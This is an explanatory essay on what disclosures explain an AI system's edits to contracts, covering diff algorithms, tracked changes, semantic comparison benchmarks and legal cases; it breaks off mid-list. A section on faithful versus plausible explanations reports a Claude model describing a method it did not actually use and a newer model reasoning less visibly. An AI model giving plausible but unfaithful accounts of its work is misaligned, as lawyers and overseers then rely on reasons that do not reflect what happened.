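# What an AI System Changed and Why: Which Disclosures Regulators Accept as an Explanation

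## Seeing a change and knowing the reason for it

Organisations use AI systems to edit contracts, score loan applicants and sort job candidates. People affected by the results may ask what the system did and why. *Output visibility* is being able to see what a system produced or altered, for example in a marked-up text or a log. *Process transparency* is being able to see how or why the system produced that output. An organisation can show every change its system made without revealing the reason for any of them. Regulators differ on how much explanation they require.

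Suppose a lawyer asks an AI model to tidy a supply contract that defines "Fees" as "amounts payable under this agreement for the first contract year". The model changes "payable" to "paid". Several pages later, clause 9 caps the supplier's liability at the Fees. That cap may now be lower, because an amount can be payable long before anyone pays it. The edit may therefore have changed the *legal effect* of clause 9, meaning the rights, duties and sums of money that follow from its text, without changing its wording.

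The model's operator could disclose three things about this edit:

- the marked-up text, with "payable" struck out and "paid" put in. Lawyers call such a display a redline and programmers call it a diff; the plain word for both is a *comparison*.
- a *stated reason*, which is a sentence by a person or a model saying why the change happened. Here it might be "simplified wording".
- evidence of what in the model produced the edit, such as measurements of which internal states made "paid" the likelier word.

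Commercial products already show what changed, and some add a written comment. The documentation for Microsoft's *Legal Agent*, an assistant inside Word, describes tracked changes and optional comments that explain them. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word*, the help page for an add-in from the company that makes the Claude models, promises "a clear audit trail of what Claude changed". When the add-in works through a reviewer's comments, it also replies to each one with a note on what it did, rather than why. Neither company's page offers evidence from inside the model. Microsoft also keeps no chat logs for its agent, and Anthropic said that enterprise audit logs did not cover its add-in, which was then in beta. A lawyer who comes back a month later to find out what happened to "payable" would have the redline, perhaps a comment, and possibly no record of the instruction that led to the edit.

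### Three meanings of "process"

"Process" is an awkward word here, because people use it for three different things.

| Sense of "process" | The question, put to the contract | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: how people built, tested and supervise the system | Who chose this model for contract work, and how did they test it? | Policies, test results, the names of those responsible |
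| The reason for one result | Why did "payable" become "paid" in this definition? | An account of what actually led to this edit |
| The computation | Which internal operations favoured "paid" over "payable"? | Measurements taken inside the model |

Official guidance does not settle the vocabulary. In May 2020, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance on explaining AI decisions. SCL's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) noted at the time that the guidance is not a statutory code. One part of it, *What goes into an explanation?*, divides explanations into "process-based" and "outcome-based". A process-based explanation demonstrates good governance across the system's design and use. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasoning behind a particular result, including how the model's components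 turned inputs into outputs. Someone who asks why "payable" became "paid" is therefore asking for an outcome-based explanation in the ICO's terms, even though in ordinary English the question is about process.

The Alan Turing Institute's *AI in Financial Services* (2021) makes a different distinction. It uses "system transparency" for access to a system's logic and "process transparency" for information about its design, development and deployment. A bank could provide process transparency in that narrow sense by publishing its whole testing regime, without explaining why it refused any particular loan. The phrase "process transparency" is nearly useless unless the speaker specifies whether it refers to governance, the reason for one result, or the computation.

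A software company can have an excellent governance file and still not know why its model altered one definition. An engineer could, in principle, trace every multiplication behind the word "paid" and still be unable to give a reason that a lawyer would recognise. Sometimes the reason lies outside the model. If the lawyer had told the model to prefer short words, that instruction would explain much of the edit, and nobody would need to look at the computation to find it. The lawyer's reasons for accepting the edit matter too. Where a person decides with an AI system's help, the ICO wants the explanation to cover how and why that person reached the judgement.

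### Why nobody can simply read a model

A *large language model* is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, and repeats. The probabilities come from a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts the parameters over an enormous body of text until the predictions improve, rather than setting them by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

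A lender's formula might start every applicant at 300 points and add one point for each £10 of weekly income. Anyone can see which input counts, how much it counts, and that a score of 400 takes an income of £1,000 a week, so the formula serves as its own explanation. The owner of a language model can print out its parameters too, but the printout shows none of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, because models spread information widely across their neurons, the small units that make up the network. Barez and colleagues add that a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. A model is therefore unlikely to have one neuron for "shorten this" and another for "mind the liability cap".

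This picture is disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence and can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata says it was responding to a V shape they share. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of language models by Goodfire researchers Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), found that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described briefly. Others are unpersuaded. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand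 less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis. Even if it holds up, a description of every neuron is more like a parts list than an explanation of one edit. An explanation has to show which parts acted together, on this contract, to favour "paid". Researchers have methods for tracing this, and Barez and colleagues report in their survey that most of them explain the choice of a single token, which fits the choice of "paid". But an explanation also has to cover why the model changed that definition at all, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. Barez and colleagues also warn that a tracing can find one genuine pathway and miss others that contributed just as much.

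### Faithful and plausible explanations

The stated reason is the easiest explanation for an operator to give, but its value depends on whether it is faithful or only plausible, a standard distinction in the study of language software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can be faithful, plausible, or both. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) applies the distinction to explanations that language models write about themselves, and defines a plausible one as coherent with human reasoning and understanding.

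*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines the internal computation of a Claude model as it adds 36 and 59. It identifies two parallel paths, one that roughly estimates the total and one that works out the last digit exactly, which combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1. That method is a correct way to add, but it was not what the model had computed, and nobody could have known this from reading the explanation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do sums separately, without such a guide.

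The same could be true of "simplified wording". That explanation is faithful if the model made the change because it tends to swap longer words for shorter ones. But the model may have written "fees paid" because the phrase was common in the liability clauses in its training text, in which case the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The redline and the comment in the margin would be identical in both cases.

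Even a faithful reason for an edit may not tell the reader how the edit affects the rest of the document. Suppose the model changed the word only because "paid" is shorter, and gives that as its reason. The lawyer then knows what caused the edit but still doesn't know what it does to clause 9.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that when legal consequences depend on an explanation, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. That seems right for contracts, because a careful lawyer will look again at a change with no stated reason but may move on if the reason sounds plausible. The risk may also be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so less of the computation appears in text a person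 could read.

### Who needs the explanation, and for what

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility to faithfulness and plausibility as a quality of explanations. Utility is whether an explanation helps its readers do what they set out to do, so judging it requires knowing who they are. The ICO lists three main audiences for explanations of AI decisions: the people a decision affects, the staff whose decisions the AI system supports, and the auditors or outside reviewers who oversee the system.

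The *affected person* is the person a decision is about, such as a refused borrower, who needs an explanation in order to contest it. The ICO reasons that someone who knows the grounds for a decision can judge whether they are flawed and argue against them. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) goes further and holds that the information must be enough to make a challenge possible, which will often mean telling people about their legal rights as well as about the model. The ICO adds that an explanation can also help people learn what to change before applying again. A *counterfactual explanation*, which states how the result would have differed if some input had been different, may serve that purpose well but still be of little use in an appeal. The contract fits this category loosely, because nobody has made a decision about a person. The nearest equivalent is the customer, who may one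 day recover less from the supplier than the original wording allowed.

The *professional user* is the lawyer, doctor or loan officer who works with the system and needs to check its output before relying on it. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* describes such people as buffers between the system's recommendations and those whom a bad one would hurt. They also carry some of the liability. Microsoft leaves the checking to the lawyer, warning that fluent output does not indicate legal accuracy and that its agent may miss relevant clauses in long documents. The comparison is essential for checking, and a lawyer might reasonably find a pointer to clause 9 more useful than any number of stated reasons. A loan officer might want a *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to one output.

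The *regulator* usually supervises thousands of cases at once. A single redline is of little use for that, and a single well-written sentence is even less useful. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, argues that regulators need structured records they can audit, such as logs of the model's inputs and evidence that decisions meet legal standards. Much of this is governance information, which would hardly help the refused borrower.

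Statutes rarely use the terms output visibility or process transparency, so their wording has to be matched to these categories. A duty to keep a log requires output visibility. A duty on a *deployer* (the EU's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority) to assign trained staff to oversee the system concerns process in the governance sense. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give its *principal reasons*, the main factors behind the refusal, which is a duty to give the reason for one result. Other wording is ambiguous. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions, which on its face could mean the reason for one result, the computation, or some of each.

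## How a comparison of two texts is made and what it leaves out

A comparison is the easiest disclosure to produce, because software can make one from the two texts without access to the model that did the editing. The software splits each version into units, such as characters, words or lines. It then finds the longest series of units that appears in both versions in the same order, treats that series as unchanged, and marks everything else as deleted or inserted. Computer scientists call this series the *longest common subsequence*. Its units need not be adjacent, so it can continue past a changed word.

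*An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison* (Hunt and McIlroy, 1976) describes diff, a Bell Laboratories program that compares files line by line. It is designed to report the fewest line changes that turn one file into the other, which is equivalent to leaving the most lines unchanged. The method ignores meaning, so in a word-by-word comparison, changing "a" to "the" counts the same as changing "and" to "or".

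### The "payable" edit, worked by hand

The definition in the supply contract used to read "amounts payable under this agreement for the first contract year", and "payable" is now "paid". Each version has ten words. Hunt and McIlroy start from a simple method that fills in a table, with the old words down the side and the new words along the top. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence up to that point. Writing P(i, j) for the cell in row i and column j, the rule is:

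- if old word i and new word j are the same, P(i, j) = 1 + P(i−1, j−1), which is one more than the cell diagonally up and to the left;
- if they differ, P(i, j) is the larger of P(i−1, j) and P(i, j−1), the cells above and to the left.

Cells outside the table count as zero. The first three words of each version give this:

| | amounts | paid | under |
|---|---|---|---|
| **amounts** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
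| **payable** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **under** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 1 in the top left corner records the match on "amounts". "Payable" and "paid" match nothing, so the count stays at 1 until "under" matches "under" and raises it to 2. The remaining seven words match one for one, so the last cell of the full table holds 9. To produce a redline, the software traces a path from the last cell back to the first. A diagonal step through a match keeps a word, a step up strikes out an old word, and a step left inserts a new one. Here it keeps nine words, strikes out "payable" and inserts "paid".

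*An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) gives a formula for checking the result. If the old text has N units, the new text has M, and their longest common subsequence has L, the deletions and insertions total N + M − 2L. For the definition, that is 10 + 10 − 18 = 2. Myers also found a faster method that avoids filling in the whole table. Its running time depends on the number of differences, so comparing two nearly identical contracts takes very little time.

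The choice of unit changes what the reader sees:

| Unit | Deletions and insertions | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Line (with the definition on one line) | 2 | The whole definition struck out, and a new one inserted |
| Word | 2 | "payable" struck out, "paid" inserted |
| Character | 7 | "pa" kept, "yable" struck out, "id" inserted |

All three displays are accurate. The line version leaves the reader to find the altered word, and the character version is hard to read. The character version is also not unique, because "payable" contains two a's and the software could keep either one and still make seven edits.

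Ties like this are one reason different programs can produce different comparisons of the same files. Git, the version control system that most programmers use, offers four comparison algorithms. Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019), in *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?*, measured the amount of changed code in 14 Java projects and found that the figure depended on the algorithm in 1.7% to 8.2% of commits (saved sets of changes). *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (2025) reports that published accounts of Git's "histogram" algorithm disagree, so the method had to be worked out from the program's source code. The code showed that histogram sometimes gives up and hands over to a different algorithm. Anyone who wants to reproduce a comparison therefore needs to know which tool and settings produced it.

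Some settings can hide a change altogether. By default, Git's *diff options* treat anything between spaces as a word. If a user supplies a different pattern, Git compares only the text that matches it. With a pattern that matched only letters, a fee could change from £10,000 to £100,000 and Git would not mark the change.

### Changes recorded live and comparisons made afterwards

Word processors can also record edits as they happen. In Microsoft Word these are called *tracked changes*. While tracking is on, Word underlines each addition and strikes through each deletion. A *reconstructed comparison* is made later, when the software works out the differences between two finished files. Word displays both with the same kind of markings, so a reader may not know which one they are looking at, even though the two can contain different kinds of errors.

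Tracked changes show only the edits that Word recorded. Microsoft's *Track changes in Word* explains that Word stops marking edits when someone turns tracking off, and that users can choose to track only their own changes. A user can keep tracking on for everybody by locking it with a password. The "No Markup" view shows the document as if every change had been accepted, but the marks stay in the file. Accepting a change permanently removes its mark, so a colleague who opens the contract after someone has accepted the edit to "Fees" sees "paid" as ordinary text. Lawyers' standard remedy is to run a reconstructed comparison against the last version they trust. DavisRoe's *How to Compare Documents in Word* recommends this for catching outside reviewers' untracked edits.

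That remedy depends on picking the right earlier version, and the software cannot detect a wrong choice. Microsoft's *Compare document differences using the legal blackline option* has the user name one file as the original and another as the revision. If the "original" is a draft that the model had already edited, the comparison will be correct but will leave out all of the model's earlier edits. Tracked changes can cause the same omission less visibly. When the original file contains some, Word prompts the user to accept them and then compares the result. If the edit from "payable" to "paid" is a tracked change in that file, Word will use "paid" as the starting text, find "paid" in the revision too, and mark nothing.

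A reconstructed comparison also shows only the net difference. If the model changed a delivery date and the lawyer changed it back, the comparison does not mark the date. The name attached to a change is not good evidence of who made it, either. According to Microsoft's *_Application.CompareDocuments Method*, a guide for programmers who run Word's comparison from their own software, the programmer can supply the name. Under Microsoft's *Document.Compare Method*, an older command, the name defaults to the author of the revised document, or to the word "Comparison" if the file has no listed author. A lawyer's name may therefore appear beside an edit that a model made.

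The only operations in Hunt and McIlroy's program are delete, change and append, so it shows a paragraph moved from page 3 to page 9 as a deletion in one place and an insertion in the other. The reader then has to compare the two blocks by eye to learn whether any words changed. Among newer tools, Word can look for moves, and Git can colour moved lines differently. A comparison can also mark a line as deleted or added even when it occurs once in each version, and Git has an option that tries to prevent this for a chosen line.

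When a text has been heavily rewritten, the comparison is still complete and accurate, but it no longer helps anyone see what is different. If the two texts have no words in common, L is zero and Myers's formula gives N + M edits, so the software deletes every old word and inserts every new one. Most rewrites share some words with the original, but the result can be even harder to read, because the algorithm keeps any stray "the" or "of" that falls in the same order in both texts.

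### What no comparison contains

Word's comparison can cover text, formatting, capital letters, spacing, tables, headers, footnotes, text boxes, fields, comments and moves. A user can switch any of these off, and a comparison without tables would miss a new price in a fee schedule. But even with everything switched on, some things are missing:

- The reason for the edit. A comment in the margin may offer one, but a person or a model has to write it, and the software only copies it across.
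- The alternatives. The model may have given "due" almost the same probability as "paid", or come close to leaving "payable" alone. Only the winning word reaches the page.
- What the editor read and decided to keep. An unmarked clause looks the same whether the model checked it against the new definition or never took it into account.
- Effects on unmarked text. Clause 9 still caps liability at "the Fees", letter for letter, so the software has nothing to mark there.

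Unchanged text is also hard to interpret in code. Ciziks, Meirelles and Gerosa (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Stability Across Reviews in the Linux Kernel*, followed 10,117 functions (named blocks of code) through successive versions of proposed changes to one part of Linux. The text of 75.3% of them was identical in the first and last versions. The researchers warn that this could mean a reviewer had no objections or that no reviewer touched the function.

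No study of the two finished texts could recover with certainty the reason for an edit or the alternatives to it, because these belong to the edit's history. The effects on meaning do follow from the texts, so software that compared meanings might detect some of them. Researchers have tried to build such software.

### Reducing similarity to one number

The cheapest approach uses *embeddings*. A neural network turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Software then treats the two lists as arrows, u and v, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

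cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, so length does not affect the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, but a score of 0.99 does not prove that an edit left the meaning unchanged.

A high similarity score does not mean that an edit was small. Ciziks and colleagues used a network called UniXcoder to represent each function as a list of 768 numbers, then measured how similar the lists were before and after each edit. Functions with a single changed line averaged 0.994. Functions with more than 100 changed lines still averaged 0.982, although a typical function in the collection was only about 40 lines long. Pairs of unrelated functions averaged 0.910, so the useful part of the scale runs from about 0.91 to 1, and even very large edits score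 near the top of it. Averaging across a whole set of changes raises the score further because every unchanged function scores exactly 1. The average was 0.997 for all 10,117 functions and 0.990 for those whose text differed between the first and last versions.

Ciziks and colleagues think the likely cause of the high similarity scores is dilution. The network produces a list of numbers for each token and then averages the lists. If one token out of n changes and its list shifts by d, the average shifts by only d/n, or d/500 in a clause of 500 tokens. This is slightly simplified, because the lists for neighbouring tokens also respond to the new word, but it explains why a harmless spacing change and a critical correction can get almost the same score. The researchers leave open how much of the high similarity is real, because reviewers may have preserved the purpose of most of these functions.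 But they cite work by Farhad and Dass on security flaws, which found scores near 0.99 for almost every pair of vulnerable and repaired functions, whether or not the repair fixed a real flaw.

The comparison would probably work less well for contracts than for code. UniXcoder processes at most 512 tokens and drops the rest, which seldom matters for a 40-line function. In a 30-page agreement, it would miss an edit on page 5 unless someone first split the document.

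A language model can read both versions and score their similarity, but that score also becomes less sensitive to an edit as the text gets longer. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) altered one sentence in each of a set of Wikipedia passages by inserting a "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. Seven language models then rated the similarity of the altered passage to the original from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average of 52 when the passage was a single sentence and the edit negated it. When the negated sentence was in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, it gave 99% of the pairs a score of 90 or more. The older GPT-4o scored only 16% of them that high, so a pass mark that suited one model would not work for the other.

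These high scores are not exactly errors, because the researchers' instructions rewarded shared subject matter and a passage with one changed sentence out of 19 still has mostly the same content. But a lawyer wants to know whether anything important changed anywhere in the document, and an overall score doesn't measure that. Stricter instructions helped only partly. When the researchers reserved the top score band for "completely equivalent" documents, Google's Gemma 4 scored negations much lower but still put 75% of the and/or swaps in that band. Of the three types of edit, all seven models penalised and/or swaps the least.

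### Labelling differences passage by passage

A more promising approach asks the software to point to each difference and say what kind it is. Rykov, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs*, a paper from a student workshop at a computational linguistics conference, introduced a test of this called LegDiff. It consists of 154 pairs of paragraphs from nine Russian legal codes, including the forest, civil, labour and tax codes. Annotators matched up passages within each pair and gave each match one of three labels:

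- *equivalent*, for passages that are identical or say the same thing in other words (262 cases);
- *contradiction*, for passages about the same point with incompatible content (85 cases);
- *addition*, for new information that does not conflict with the other paragraph (111 cases).

The dataset has 458 labelled pairs of passages. The annotators' raw agreement was 71.2% before adjudication, so people find the task hard too. The researchers also paraphrased the equivalent passages so that software could not pass by matching words.

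Each system had to find the passages and label them. An answer counted only if the label was right and both passages matched the annotators' choices. A passage matched if at least 80% of the distinct words in the system's and annotators' versions combined appeared in both. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that were right with the share of the annotators' labels that it found. A perfect score is 100.

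| System | Contradiction | Addition | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| difflib (ordinary text comparison) | 7.64 | 34.78 | 23.18 |
| mmBERT, trained for the task | 3.60 | 27.91 | 33.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 5.00 | 45.54 | 63.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained for the task | 7.55 | 46.39 | 63.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained for the task | 10.06 | 50.93 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.23 | 70.00 | 53.33 |
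| GPT-5.2 | 29.79 | 72.53 | 52.73 |

Contradictions matter most to a lawyer, and every system did worst on them. Training on the task with 907 artificial examples did little to improve those scores. The largest Qwen model scored 10.58 on contradictions before training and 10.06 after, while its score for equivalent passages rose from 46.35 to 64.62.

Strict scoring accounts for some of this. Contradictions tend to be short, averaging 72 characters compared with 197 for equivalent passages, so a one-word error is more likely to make an answer fail. If the annotators had marked "payable" and a model marked "amounts payable", the overlap would be one word out of two, and the answer would count as wrong. When Rykov and colleagues lowered the required overlap from 80% to 25%, GPT-5.2's score for equivalent passages rose to 93.13. Its score for contradictions reached only 51.06, so imprecise boundaries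 cannot be the whole explanation.

The researchers also ran the test without the paraphrasing, and difflib's score for equivalent passages rose from 23.18 to a perfect 100. The meaning was the same in both runs, so the difference shows how much heavy rewriting lowers the score. On the unparaphrased text, difflib scored 40.19 for contradictions, close to GPT-5.2's 44.44. An ordinary redline may therefore find conflicting passages in a lightly edited contract nearly as well as those models did. But it treats every replacement as a contradiction, so the lawyer still has to sort out the harmless ones.

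LegDiff is small, and both commercial models in it have successors. A smaller English version, with 44 pairs of paragraphs, gave similar results, including 27.91 for GPT-5.2 on contradictions. A larger worry is that scores on constructed tests may not carry over to ordinary documents. *SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) uses 224 Swiss government web pages whose English, German, French and Italian versions differed naturally. Annotators marked how far each word differed in meaning. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task had correlations with human labels of about 80 out of 100 on artificial data, but between 1 and 5 on the real pages. The best system for each language pair reached 12 to 26 on those pages, while pairs of human annotators reached 44 to 65. Those models are old now and the task crossed languages, so the figures are a poor guide to current performance on an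 English contract. The size of the drop is still a reason to test such tools on real edits.

A system with a perfect score on LegDiff could still miss a change in a clause's effect. It would presumably label "payable" and "paid" a contradiction, which is more than a redline does. But it would label the two versions of clause 9 equivalent because their wording is identical. That label would be correct under LegDiff's definition, even though the amount the customer can recover may have fallen.

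## How a small edit changes the legal effect of a clause

What the "payable" edit costs the customer depends on how much it has paid when something goes wrong. Suppose the supplier charges £100,000 a month, the customer has paid for one month, and a failure by the supplier then causes the customer a loss of £900,000. Clause 9 caps the supplier's liability at the Fees, so the customer recovers its loss or the cap, whichever is smaller:

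recovery = min(loss, cap)

Under the original definition, the Fees are the amounts payable for the first contract year, which total £1,200,000 (12 × £100,000). The £900,000 loss is below that cap, so the customer recovers all of it. Under the edited definition, the Fees are the amounts paid, which so far total £100,000. The customer recovers £100,000 and bears the other £800,000. A comparison of the two versions shows one changed word in the definitions and no change in clause 9.

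The gap narrows as the customer makes more payments:

| Months paid | Recovery under "payable" | Cap under "paid" | Recovery under "paid" | Cost of the edit to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £900,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £800,000 |
| 6 | £900,000 | £600,000 | £600,000 | £300,000 |
| 9 | £900,000 | £900,000 | £900,000 | £0 |
| 12 | £900,000 | £1,200,000 | £900,000 | £0 |

A reviewer who tested the new wording on a contract in its tenth month would find nothing wrong with it. But under the new wording, a customer that withholds payment because the service is poor also lowers the cap on its own claim. The new wording also sets no cutoff date for counting payments. The table uses the date of the failure, but the customer could argue that later payments count as well.

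Both wordings are common enough that neither looks like a mistake. *Managing Liability*, an article by the law firm Haynes Boone on a dispute between Drax and its IT supplier Wipro, describes a cap of 150% of the supplier's charges. For a claim in the first year, the cap was about £11.5 million, 150% of the £7,671,118 payable in the first 12 months. Atkin Chambers, a group of English barristers, quotes a contract between the software supplier Triple Point and its customer PTT that limited liability to the "Contract Price received".

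The difference decided *Baldwin Hackett and Meeks, Inc. v. Early Warning Services, LLC* (2025), a case in the Eighth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. BHMI, a small company in Nebraska, had agreed to lease software to the operator of the payment network Zelle. The customer abandoned the project before installation, and BHMI sued for the $1,884,000 it would have received under the lease. But the lease capped each side's liability at the fees "paid" under it. The trial court pointed out that this was not the same as fees owed, and BHMI recovered nothing. The customer had paid about $1.6 million for preparatory work, but under a separate agreement. BHMI had drafted the lease itself, and its lawyer explained that the cap was there because a 50-person firm could not survive an enormous lawsuit if the software failed.

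### Seven kinds of small edit

| Kind | Before | After | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty words | The supplier shall repair faults within two days. | The supplier may repair faults within two days. | A duty becomes an option. |
| Connectors | The customer may cancel if a delivery is late and incomplete. | The customer may cancel if a delivery is late or incomplete. | One failing is now enough. |
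| Qualifiers | The supplier shall use best efforts to restore service. | The supplier shall use reasonable efforts to restore service. | The supplier may have to do less, though not every court distinguishes the two phrases. |
| Scope and punctuation | The supplier shall replace the pumps, which are worn. | The supplier shall replace the pumps which are worn. | The duty covers only the worn pumps, not all of them. |
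| Defined terms | "Fees" means amounts payable. | "Fees" means amounts paid. | Every clause that uses "Fees" may change. |
| Cross-references | Subject to clause 9, the supplier shall pay for all losses. | Subject to clause 8, the supplier shall pay for all losses. | The cap in clause 9 may no longer apply. |
| Omissions | Neither party is liable for lost profits. | (No sentence) | The general law decides who bears lost profits. |

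Edits to duty words, connectors, qualifiers and punctuation usually change the meaning of the sentence that contains them, so a careful reader can often work out the effect from that sentence. Even so, a missing comma is easy to overlook, and "reasonable efforts" means little to someone who does not know how courts treat it. An edit to a defined term or a cross-reference takes effect elsewhere, so the reader has to find the affected text.

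A cross-reference can also go wrong when nobody edits it. If the model inserts a new clause 5, the old clause 9 becomes clause 10. A reference typed by hand as "clause 9" now points to what used to be clause 8. The comparison marks the new clause but not the broken reference.

If the model deletes the sentence about lost profits, a comparison of the drafts shows the deletion and the reader can object, but the comparison doesn't reveal the omission if no draft ever contained such a sentence.

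### A comma in Maine's overtime law

Five delivery drivers sued a dairy in Maine for overtime pay. The state's overtime law did not cover the "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution" of perishable foods and some other products. The drivers distributed such food but did not pack it, so they had a right to overtime only if "distribution" described what the packing was for and was not a separate activity on the list. A comma after "shipment" would have made it a separate activity and settled the case in the dairy's favour.

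In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, found respectable arguments on both sides. A list normally has an "or" before its last item, and the only "or" here came before "distribution", suggesting that distribution was a separate item, as the dairy argued. The state's drafting manual also called for leaving out the final comma in a list. But every undisputed activity on the list ended in "-ing", while "distribution" matched "shipment", which was plainly a purpose of packing. The manual also included a warning to take care when an item in a list had a modifier, as "packing" did.

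The court then compared two versions of the wording, as comparison software would. The dairy argued that the 1965 exemption had grown out of a definition in a 1961 law. That definition covered employment "in" packing products for shipment and "in" distributing them, and the repeated "in" made the two activities clearly separate. The 1965 wording dropped the second "in" and changed "distributing" to "distribution". The judges reasoned that the legislature had no reason to make either change if it still meant to exclude drivers. But they found no record of what the exemption was for and did not treat the differences as decisive. They ruled for the drivers because Maine courts read ambiguous wage laws in the way that best serves the laws' protective purpose.

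Comparing the two laws therefore revealed the problem but did not resolve it. A specific reason for the change might have resolved it, because Maine's courts look at legislative history when a statute's wording is unclear. A note from 1965 saying that drivers should receive overtime would have been strong evidence, but a note saying only "simplified wording" would not have helped the judges.

### Four words in the US Copyright Act

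In 1999 Congress added the words "as a sound recording" to section 101 of the Copyright Act, which lists the kinds of commissioned works that can count as *works made for hire*. If the parties agree in writing that such a work is made for hire, the law treats whoever commissioned it as its author.

The insertion mattered because of section 203, which Congress left unchanged. Section 203 lets authors who sign away their rights take them back after 35 years, which gives someone who sold a future hit cheaply a second chance to bargain. It does not apply to works made for hire. Recording contracts almost always called recordings works made for hire, but for a commissioned recording that label had no legal force unless the recording fitted a category on the list. The four new words meant that performers could lose their right to reclaim their recordings. Similarly, editing the definition of "Fees"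 in the supply contract changes the effect of clause 9.

Congress made the change under the heading "Technical Amendments", but Marybeth Peters, who ran the US Copyright Office, testified in *Sound Recordings as Works Made for Hire* (2000) that it was substantive because it added a new category to the law. The record companies thought it only clarified existing law, since a song on an album could already count as a contribution to a collective work, another category on the list. Peters accepted that this theory might hold for albums but pointed out that people might soon buy songs one at a time. She also saw merit in the amendment, because a single recording could have a dozen authors and any of them might make unreasonable demands of the record company, but she thought it struck the wrong balance.

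The House Judiciary Committee's *United States Copyright Office and Sound Recordings as Work Made for Hire* (2000), the record of the hearing where Peters testified, shows that the words were not hidden. Howard Coble, who chaired the hearing, said congressional staff had several days to review the provision and nobody objected. He had at first thought it summarized existing practice. Howard Berman, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the hearing, concluded that the change was not technical, but he thought the people who had called it technical believed what they said.

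The staff had in effect seen a comparison, which would have shown the four words but not marked section 203. They also had the stated reason for the amendment. It was sincere if Berman was right, but it probably made things worse by suggesting that nobody needed to look further. The staff needed a statement of the amendment's effect, such as "performers may lose the right to reclaim their recordings after 35 years".

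The U.S. Congress' *Work Made For Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000* (2000) deleted the four words. But a court might have concluded from the deletion that Congress wanted to keep recordings off the list, which would have left the record companies worse off than before 1999. Congress therefore added a paragraph directing courts to read the definition as if it had passed neither the insertion nor the deletion. The original question remained unsettled, as Jeweler (2001) explained in *The "Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000"*, a report by Congress's research service. The list was the same after 2000 as it had been before 1999, and the new paragraph was the only trace of the two changes in the text.

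### A clause that nobody wrote

The Sands casino in Atlantic City hired the construction company Perini to manage a renovation for a $600,000 fee. The work included an ornamental glass facade to draw people in from the boardwalk. Perini finished late, and arbitrators awarded the casino more than $14.5 million in lost profits, about 24 times the fee. The judges of the Supreme Court of New Jersey said that the size of the award troubled them, but they declined to overturn it because they could set aside an arbitration award only for a gross error of law and found none (*Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino, Inc.*, 1992).

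The contract did not mention lost profits, and Perini argued that neither side had therefore expected anyone to pay for them. But unless the parties agree otherwise, someone who breaks a contract must pay for the losses they had reason to foresee when they made it, and Perini knew that the casino wanted the work finished before its busy summer season. The court noted that Perini might have bargained for a clause ruling out damages for delay or fixing the amount in advance. A waiver of *consequential damages*, meaning knock-on losses such as lost profits, would also have protected Perini.

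Comparing drafts could have revealed the missing waiver of consequential damages only if an earlier draft had contained one. Comparing the contract with an industry form might not have helped either. A trade association told the court that the contract was substantially the same as its own standard document, which was modelled on forms from the American Institute of Architects. According to *Timeless Lessons*, an article by the law firm MDMC, the institute responded to the case by adding a waiver of consequential damages to its standard conditions. A comparison with those newer conditions would show that the contract lacked the waiver.

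Perini needed someone who knew the general rule about foreseeable losses and noticed that nothing in the contract overrode it. A stated reason could not have helped, because there was no edit to explain.

### When a comparison is enough

A comparison is enough for a reader to decide whether to accept an edit when four conditions hold:

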